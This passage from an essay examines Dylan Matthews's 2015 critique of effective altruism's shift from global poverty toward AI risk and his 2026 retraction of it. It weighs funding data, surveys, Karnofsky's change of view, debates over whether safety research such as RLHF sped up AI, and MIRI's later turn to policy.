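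AI is part of the reason for the increase. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that the funder expects much more philanthropic money in coming years and wants charities to be ready for it. Moore expects some of that money to come from people such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who pledged a tenth of his income as a student. Coefficient Giving also thinks advanced AI, if it goes well, could make the world so rich that aid becomes less necessary, which is a reason to spend on the poor now. But it calls the $1 billion a "one-off surge" and warns that the future money depends on very volatile assets. Its spending on AI is also growing.

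The funding figures therefore count against Matthews if he meant that the poor would receive less, since they are receiving more, but support him if he meant that AI would take a much larger share of the movement's largest fortune. The chief executive acknowledges in the letter that some budget decisions about that fortune are still zero-sum.

Careers advice is better evidence for Matthews's view that AI was taking over the movement. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. Its *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (March 2025) announced that the organisation would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. It thought companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030. It would keep its old articles online and continue to list other jobs, but do "little to no investigation"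 into careers unrelated to AI. The organisation accepted that other causes would be more neglected as a result, and called the decision a bet that might not pay off. It denied that its values had changed. AI still displaced other causes, because staff who could have researched careers in global health were now working on AI.

### Was poverty a second-class cause?

Matthews had also complained about how AI supporters talked about everyone else's work. Hutchinson and her colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism agreed with him about the "rounding error" remark, and wrote that dismissing the suffering of people in poverty was "not defensible". They added that those focused on AI were a minority and that several of the movement's main organisations still worked on poverty. They also pointed out that the audience had heard, just before the AI panel, from Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100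 million a year of Google's giving to education, development and renewable energy.

The staff also argued that reducing poverty helps future generations, since healthier people get a better education, produce more and are less likely to fight. This is a good reason to value the work, but it doesn't refute the people Matthews quoted. Anyone who accepted Bostrom's figures could count all these benefits and still find them tiny compared with a small reduction in the risk of extinction. The staff rejected that conclusion without saying which step of the calculation was wrong.

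A commenter on Carey's post thought the problem went beyond a few tactless remarks. The commenter wrote that poverty was "increasingly marginalised and dismissed", and that some organisations featured it prominently in their publicity mainly to recruit people they could then steer towards existential risk or meta-charity. According to the commenter, other members could treat those who still favoured poverty work as beginners who did not yet understand the argument. The commenter favoured poverty charities and had not been able to attend the conference. The accusation is hard to check because the commenter declined to name the organisations.

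The later surveys are consistent with the charge of bias. People arrive caring about poverty and move towards AI, and the most engaged members care most about AI. But the same pattern would appear if newcomers heard the arguments and found them convincing, or if people who cared about poverty had less reason to become deeply involved. In its 2019 results, Rethink Priorities cautioned against inferring too strong a link between involvement and choice of cause.

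### "The computer science majors have convinced each other"

Matthews attributed the shift to people with computer science degrees deciding that the world needed more computer science. In *No, CS majors didn’t delude themselves*, published that December, Wiblin (2015) replied that the early worriers were more often mathematicians, philosophers or people who worked across several fields than computer scientists, who had been relatively hard to persuade. He himself had been studying genetics and economics.

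This corrects the description, but much of the suspicion remains. One reader suggested Matthews should have written "math" or "math and philosophy", and MIRI's programme of proving theorems would suit mathematicians at least as well as programmers.

Wiblin also thought belief in AI risk was too bleak to be self-serving, since many people who accepted it concluded that the problem might have no solution, or that they lacked the skills to help, and became anxious and despondent. Some surely did, but others may have felt flattered to belong to a small group who understood the danger. Those who despaired were also perhaps less likely to attend a conference.

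His third reason was that nearly everyone he knew who worried about AI had previously expected to do a lot of good by working on poverty or factory farming, so they didn't need AI to feel useful. The 2019 survey supports the general pattern, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, is a later example. He spent most of his career there on global health and US policy, and at first doubted that AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed. But members would also change their minds after joining if they had "convinced each other," as Matthews put it, and the survey can't distinguish the effect of good arguments from the influence of friends.

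In 2015, financial incentives seemed to count against Matthews's suggestion of bias. Kaufman observed that the high salaries in computer science were at ordinary companies, so a programmer who wanted a flattering theory would do better to believe in earning to give. Another reader thought that publicising the dangers of AI went against the tech industry's interests. Kaufman's point is weaker now. Berger's letter mentions that people Coefficient Giving tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at large AI companies.

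### Can anyone's worry count as evidence?

Wiblin thought Matthews's argument would fail even if its description of the believers were correct. If chefs, musicians and copy editors were alarmed about AI while computer scientists were calm, nobody would find the alarm more convincing just because chefs had nothing to gain. Someone who dismisses the experts as self-interested and everyone else as ignorant makes their view "unresponsive to anyone else's judgement". Wiblin added that the people closest to a technology are usually the first to notice its dangers, as he supposed physicists had been with nuclear weapons.

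Carey had made the same point in August, complaining that people trying to reduce AI risk "can't win". He defended them with three short biographies. Yudkowsky had set out to build AI and switched to making it safe, Bostrom had come to the subject from philosophy, and Russell was an established AI professor who became worried during a sabbatical.

The argument is right that a computer science degree is no reason to disbelieve someone about computers, but a sceptic can discount what experts say without ignoring it. As a reader replied to Wiblin, researchers in most fields think their own field is very important, so hearing it from one more group is weak evidence either way. Such testimony deserves some weight, and more when the person giving it had something to lose. Russell's therefore deserves more than Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's, because he was questioning the aims of a field in which he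 had already made his name.

One conference attendee commented on Carey's post that many people had moved into computer science because they were worried about AI. The large number of programmers at the conference could therefore be a result of concern about AI rather than its cause. The same attendee thought Matthews was applying a double standard, since animal advocates and poverty campaigners could equally be accused of promoting the cause they started with.

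Another of Wiblin's readers interpreted Matthews more charitably, suggesting that computer scientists may have been right to worry about AI but biased in being too quick to assume that the answer was more computer science, rather than lobbying or changing how society approaches the technology. The reader also offered replies to this criticism, including that people often do best to work on what they know and that this problem may need technical research. Carey had already listed political work, such as briefing politicians and organising concerned researchers.

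This is the most plausible version of the charge for 2015. Matthews had seen little that could be done about AI except more research, and one EA Forum member had already asked why so few people discussed regulation. Evidence could also settle it by showing which kinds of work reduce the risk.

### Testing the demographic charge

Matthews blamed the movement's "intellectual blinders" on both its members' demographics and their degrees. Hutchinson and her colleague agreed that the movement could become more diverse, and said that their organisation employed someone full-time to make it more inclusive. They did not discuss whether a more diverse movement would care less about AI.

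Pedersen and Moss's data allow a partial test. They checked whether age, ethnicity, gender, student status, years in the movement or level of engagement predicted how respondents would divide the movement's resources. Engagement had by far the clearest effect. Men wanted to give only slightly more to longtermist causes than other respondents did, and being white made no substantial difference. But women and non-binary respondents rated climate change and mental health higher than men did.

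These results count against a simple version of the charge, in which white men favour AI and other members don't. They can't rule out a bias that nearly all members share, because the survey compares effective altruists only with one another. The analysis also didn't include whether respondents worked in tech, the characteristic that mattered most to Matthews's argument.

MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* (2022) restated the charge in broader terms. It described the movement's early figures, naming MacAskill, the philosopher Toby Ord, Karnofsky and Moskovitz, as linked by social, economic and professional class and by a "technocratic worldview". This description fits them better than "computer science majors" does. But MacAskill and Ord had founded Giving What We Can, which began by raising money for the global poor, and Karnofsky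 had co-founded GiveWell, so any explanation of the movement's interest in AI based on their class and outlook would also have to account for its interest in bednets.

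## How the article has been read since, and Matthews's retraction

### The press rule

In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews wrote that the 2015 conference was on the record for journalists, and that his actions led to a different rule at every later EA Global. This is the most direct effect anyone has attributed to the article.

The organisers' documents confirm the later rule but don't explain it. EA Global's *Attendee Guide* (2022), for a San Francisco conference of about 1,500 people, said that informal conversations with journalists were off the record by default and that a reporter who wanted to quote someone had to ask for an interview. *Some post-EAG thoughts on journalists*, written by an attendee, reports that the Centre for Effective Altruism said every journalist present had agreed to such terms. The attendee thought this was not enough and wanted the organisers to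 announce which outside journalists were coming. The Centre's general media advice warned members against giving interviews on the spot and recommended training first. None of these documents mentions the 2015 article, and the Centre's reply to it, *Effective altruism is a big tent*, doesn't discuss rules for the press. Matthews is therefore the only source for the reason for the rule, though he is well placed to know it.

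Matthews heard the "rounding error" remark in conversation, and under the 2022 rule he could not have printed it without the speakers' agreement. The rule lets members talk more freely, but it makes it harder for outsiders to compare what members say to each other with what the movement says in public. Much of the later argument about the movement's history concerns the difference between the two.

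### Did the movement drift?

Matthews's 2015 article described a movement that began with global poverty and was moving towards AI. He told the same story more warmly in a 2022 history of effective altruism for Vox, where he had by then co-founded Future Perfect, a section inspired by the movement. When he met effective altruists in 2013, they were a small group giving away modest incomes, but by 2022 the movement had billions of dollars and political ambitions. He wrote that it had changed his life, overwhelmingly for the better, but he was still anxious about its turn towards longtermism and its dependence on a few very rich donors. His worry about donors soon proved justified. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the largest, was found guilty of fraud in November 2023, as Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* recounts.

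In the Techdirt article, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that there was no drift. Weiss-Blatt relies on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, who distinguishes a public-facing effective altruism, concerned with giving to the poor, from a "core" that cared about AI and existential risk from the beginning. In Gleiberman's account, the work on poverty brought recruits and credibility to the core.

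The evidence comes from old forum posts. In 2011 an influential member advised the careers group later called 80,000 Hours to talk about "lives saved" in public and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". MacAskill wrote in 2012 that, for anyone who took the arguments seriously, existential risk mattered far more than relieving poverty. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered only because it eventually drew people into "the actual plot". Alexander, who defended the movement against Matthews in 2015, wrote that same year that even people like him who supported AI charities agreed they should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces".

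These posts would explain why the conference surprised Matthews, who had known the movement mainly through donors to health charities. But they come from several people over several years, and they don't establish Techdirt's stronger claim that the founders planned "from day one" to mislead donors. MacAskill also wrote in 2012 that saving a life in a poor country was still good. His remark that newcomers often came round to existential risk could describe honest persuasion as easily as a trick. The Google conference is also hard to reconcile with concealment, since the organisers put Musk and Bostrom on stage to discuss superintelligence in front of reporters who could quote anyone.

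Hutchinson and her colleague gave a different answer in *Effective altruism is a big tent*. They wrote that the movement had always been about finding the best ways to do good, "even if it takes you places you weren't originally expecting". On this view, a change of cause is a sign that the method works. This describes the ideal fairly, but it would fit any change of cause, so it can't explain why the movement turned to AI risk.

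In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (2025), Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott draw on years of interviews with effective altruists and with scientists in the fields they fund. They describe struggles between people with conflicting moral and economic expectations, rather than a straightforward shift from bednets to riskier projects. A researcher at Open Philanthropy told them of "a little bit of a disconnect" between ordinary members and leaders who had become more interested in existential risk. A fellow of Bostrom's institute said that malaria and deworming looked less important once the calculations included astronomical numbers of future people. A computer science student had at first rejected the case for AI safety because it conflicted with what he knew about machine learning, but he changed his mind after thinking more about the moral value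 of future people.

The student's account is close to what Matthews had heard at Google, and it suggests that the number of people who might live in the future persuaded some people when the technical case had not. The interviews can't show how common this was, but they do show that members were still arguing about priorities long after 2015. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the movement had a settled plan or had simply forgotten the poor.

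The online encyclopedia entry on EA Global cites Matthews's article as an example of criticism of the conference. Neither the Techdirt article nor the paper by Taillandier and colleagues cites it. Ball came across Matthews's article again in 2021 while reading Open Philanthropy's website. People evidently remembered it, but none of these sources credits it with changing the movement's priorities.

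### Karnofsky's change of mind

Holden Karnofsky had far more influence on those priorities, because he ran Open Philanthropy. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had gone from sceptic to advocate of work on AI risk, and that this change was a major reason Open Philanthropy decided to fund it.

Karnofsky explains how this happened in a longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007. He found them interesting, but few people with relevant expertise endorsed them, and he assumed the experts had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to write down. In 2012 he published a long critique of MIRI that suggested one possible counterargument, that advanced AI might remain a tool. Most of the MIRI supporters he met relied on the argument from tiny probabilities, so that argument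 was already years old when Matthews heard it at Google.

After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked on AI. He came to think that researchers in the field were mostly uninterested in the risks or afraid of seeming unserious, and had no particular reason to dismiss the risks. He expected them to ignore or attack Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but Russell agreed that the problem was real, and Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use the tool argument against the book. Reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico strengthened his new view. So did progress in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards, because it suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools.

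By early 2015 Karnofsky had decided that no academic field had real expertise on AI risk, so he gave little weight to experts' silence about it. When Matthews raised the tool objection that August, Karnofsky, who had argued for it at length, had already lost much of his confidence in it. Karnofsky's accounts don't mention the Vox article, and he had mostly changed his mind before it appeared.

Karnofsky had also given up a principle that would have favoured Matthews's side. Like Kaufman, he had distrusted projects that give little feedback on whether they are working. He concluded from the history of philanthropy that people had sometimes done great good mainly by reasoning about what was needed. But he still saw a strong case for preferring charities with good feedback, and was not certain he had been right to change his mind.

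### What Matthews took back

In April 2026, Matthews wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". He said his mistake in 2015 was dismissing the possibility that AI would improve quickly and transform society, and the possibility that preparing for this was one of the best things a person could do with a career. He did not say that he should have accepted anyone's particular estimate of the danger. He wrote that the people he met at Google disagreed about the level of danger then and still do.

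He gave three examples. Chris Olah co-founded Anthropic and more or less founded mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its answers. Amanda Askell became responsible for the personality of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research, a technical AI safety organisation. Matthews wrote that all three had bet their careers on AI becoming enormously important, and that the bet had succeeded more than he could have imagined.

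The examples show that Matthews met people who understood where the technology was going. They are weaker evidence that a typical attendee understood this, since he admits he doesn't remember everyone he spoke to, and he would naturally remember those who became well known. These people could also have been influential without doing good. Someone who thinks Anthropic has made the world more dangerous could accept everything Matthews says about these careers and draw the opposite conclusion from two of them.

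Matthews blamed two habits of thought, one of which was trust in mainstream institutions. He had reasoned that if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings, as climate scientists do, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He now thinks these institutions are worse at prediction than he believed, or have less reason to try. This trust is close to the mistake Karnofsky described ten years earlier.

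The other habit was a distaste for anything that sounded like futurism. Matthews saw himself as a "grumpy empiricist". He could think about self-driving cars, because companies were already testing them, but imagining a machine cleverer than people took too many leaps. In 2015, as he pointed out, OpenAI did not exist and nobody had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so the case for transformative AI had to rest on abstract reasoning. He still finds such reasoning unreliable in general, and cites the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, as an example of how badly it can go wrong.

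Matthews also now puts much more trust in the people who predicted transformative AI. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made forecasts for 2025 that he calls very accurate, although they underestimated AI companies' revenue. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in 2026, and by April the world was on course for $650 billion to $700 billion. These successes are a good reason to listen to the same people about next year's technology, but a weaker reason to trust them on whether AI will cause human extinction, a different kind of forecast with no track record. Matthews doesn't defer to them completely. He still thinks yearly economic growth of 30% is unlikely, but says he would have dismissed the idea outright in 2015.

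In his retraction, Matthews doesn't return to many of the 2015 article's topics, including tiny probabilities, donations to MIRI, meta-charity, the movement's demographics and his suspicion that safety research might hasten the catastrophe. He also doesn't say that the money spent on AI risk did more good than spending it on bednets would have.

Matthews left Vox in 2025 and is now a programme officer at Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety. He mentions his employer in the post. Readers have some reason to discount his praise for a community he now works in, but they can easily check his main admission, that AI advanced much further than he expected.

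### Did the people who worried about AI speed it up?

Carey answered Matthews's suspicion about safety research in 2015, in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*. He wrote that the aim was differential progress, in which safety advances faster than raw capability. Russell, for example, wanted more work on methods for machines to infer what people want from their behaviour, and less on fine-tuning deep neural networks. Carey also pointed to political work and technological forecasting, and thought it would be odd if all these efforts made the danger worse.

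This was a good answer to the claim that nothing could help. But the harm from one effort could still outweigh the good from the rest, and safety research can turn out to have commercial uses. The blogger henryaj gave an example in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, a response to Matthews's retraction. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both early effective altruists, helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it to give better ones. They intended it to align AI with what people want, but it also turned language models into useful assistants, and so into products. RLHF resembles the work Russell recommended, because in both a machine learns people's preferences from evidence about them.

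The same post argues that a small group of effective altruists worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a language model will improve with more computing power, and that this let companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training with less risk. Citing the journalist Karen Hao, henryaj adds that Amodei pressed OpenAI to use all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer to train one model, though many colleagues doubted it would work. Amodei later left to co-found Anthropic, which built leading models too. In henryaj's view, the physicist Leo Szilard set a better example when he at first kept quiet about how a nuclear chain reaction could lead to a bomb and urged colleagues to do the same.

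The post admits that all this might have happened anyway. Readers who discussed Matthews's retraction online disagreed about this. One granted that effective altruists had been right about AI's progress but saw little evidence that they had made it safer. This reader argued that companies would have studied how their models work anyway, because customers don't want a black box, and thought the movement might have done more good by sticking to malaria nets and farm animals. Another replied that nets are worth much less if AI kills everyone in a few years.

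A third reader thought the sceptic had missed a stronger criticism, that early safety advocates might have made the race between AI companies start sooner and run faster. The two criticisms are hard to combine. If commercial pressure would have produced the safety research without effective altruists, it would probably have produced RLHF and larger models without them too. Someone who blames the movement for speeding up AI has to accept that its members can change what happens, and should also be open to crediting them for useful work.

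Another reader listed some achievements: better-staffed government AI safety institutes, independent organisations that test and audit models, and programmes that train safety researchers. Many of the people involved had accepted lower pay or less glamorous jobs to do this work. Someone replied that these were means to an end, and that the sceptic had asked whether the danger had fallen. The first reader thought it was unfair to ask this yet, because AI had not been capable of causing a disaster that anyone could prevent.

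The wealth of Anthropic's founders further complicates the comparison. One participant noted that the company's seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which the participant valued at about $37.8 billion. If much of that money goes to global health, the movement's interest in AI could lead to far more bednets than its members would otherwise have bought. The outcome depends on whether Anthropic keeps its value and whether its success makes the world safer or more dangerous.

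### What became of MIRI

MIRI's later funding bears on what the $1,000 donation in Matthews's example could have achieved. Taillandier and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, whose leader had once refused to recommend MIRI, gave it $14 million between 2016 and 2023. Besides supporting MIRI's theoretical work, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, which went on to lead the AI race.

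MIRI became pessimistic about its own research. In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it put policy and public communication ahead of technical work. It thought researchers were very unlikely to learn how to make smarter-than-human AI safe in time, and it wanted governments to agree to halt development. One reader suspected that MIRI had relied too heavily on its own framing of the problem and then concluded that further efforts were doomed. The reader wanted more people to try different approaches.

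Outsiders can't easily judge what the research achieved. A reader of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* asked for a list of MIRI's results and budgets over several years. The reader understood that MIRI had kept most of its work private for fear that others might misuse it. This resembles Szilard's early secrecy and might have prevented some harm, but it also left donors with even less of the feedback that Kaufman had found lacking in 2015.

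By MIRI's own account, a $1,000 donation that year to help fund the mathematics of safe AI would therefore have achieved little toward that goal. It may still have helped keep together a group that now campaigns for a halt.
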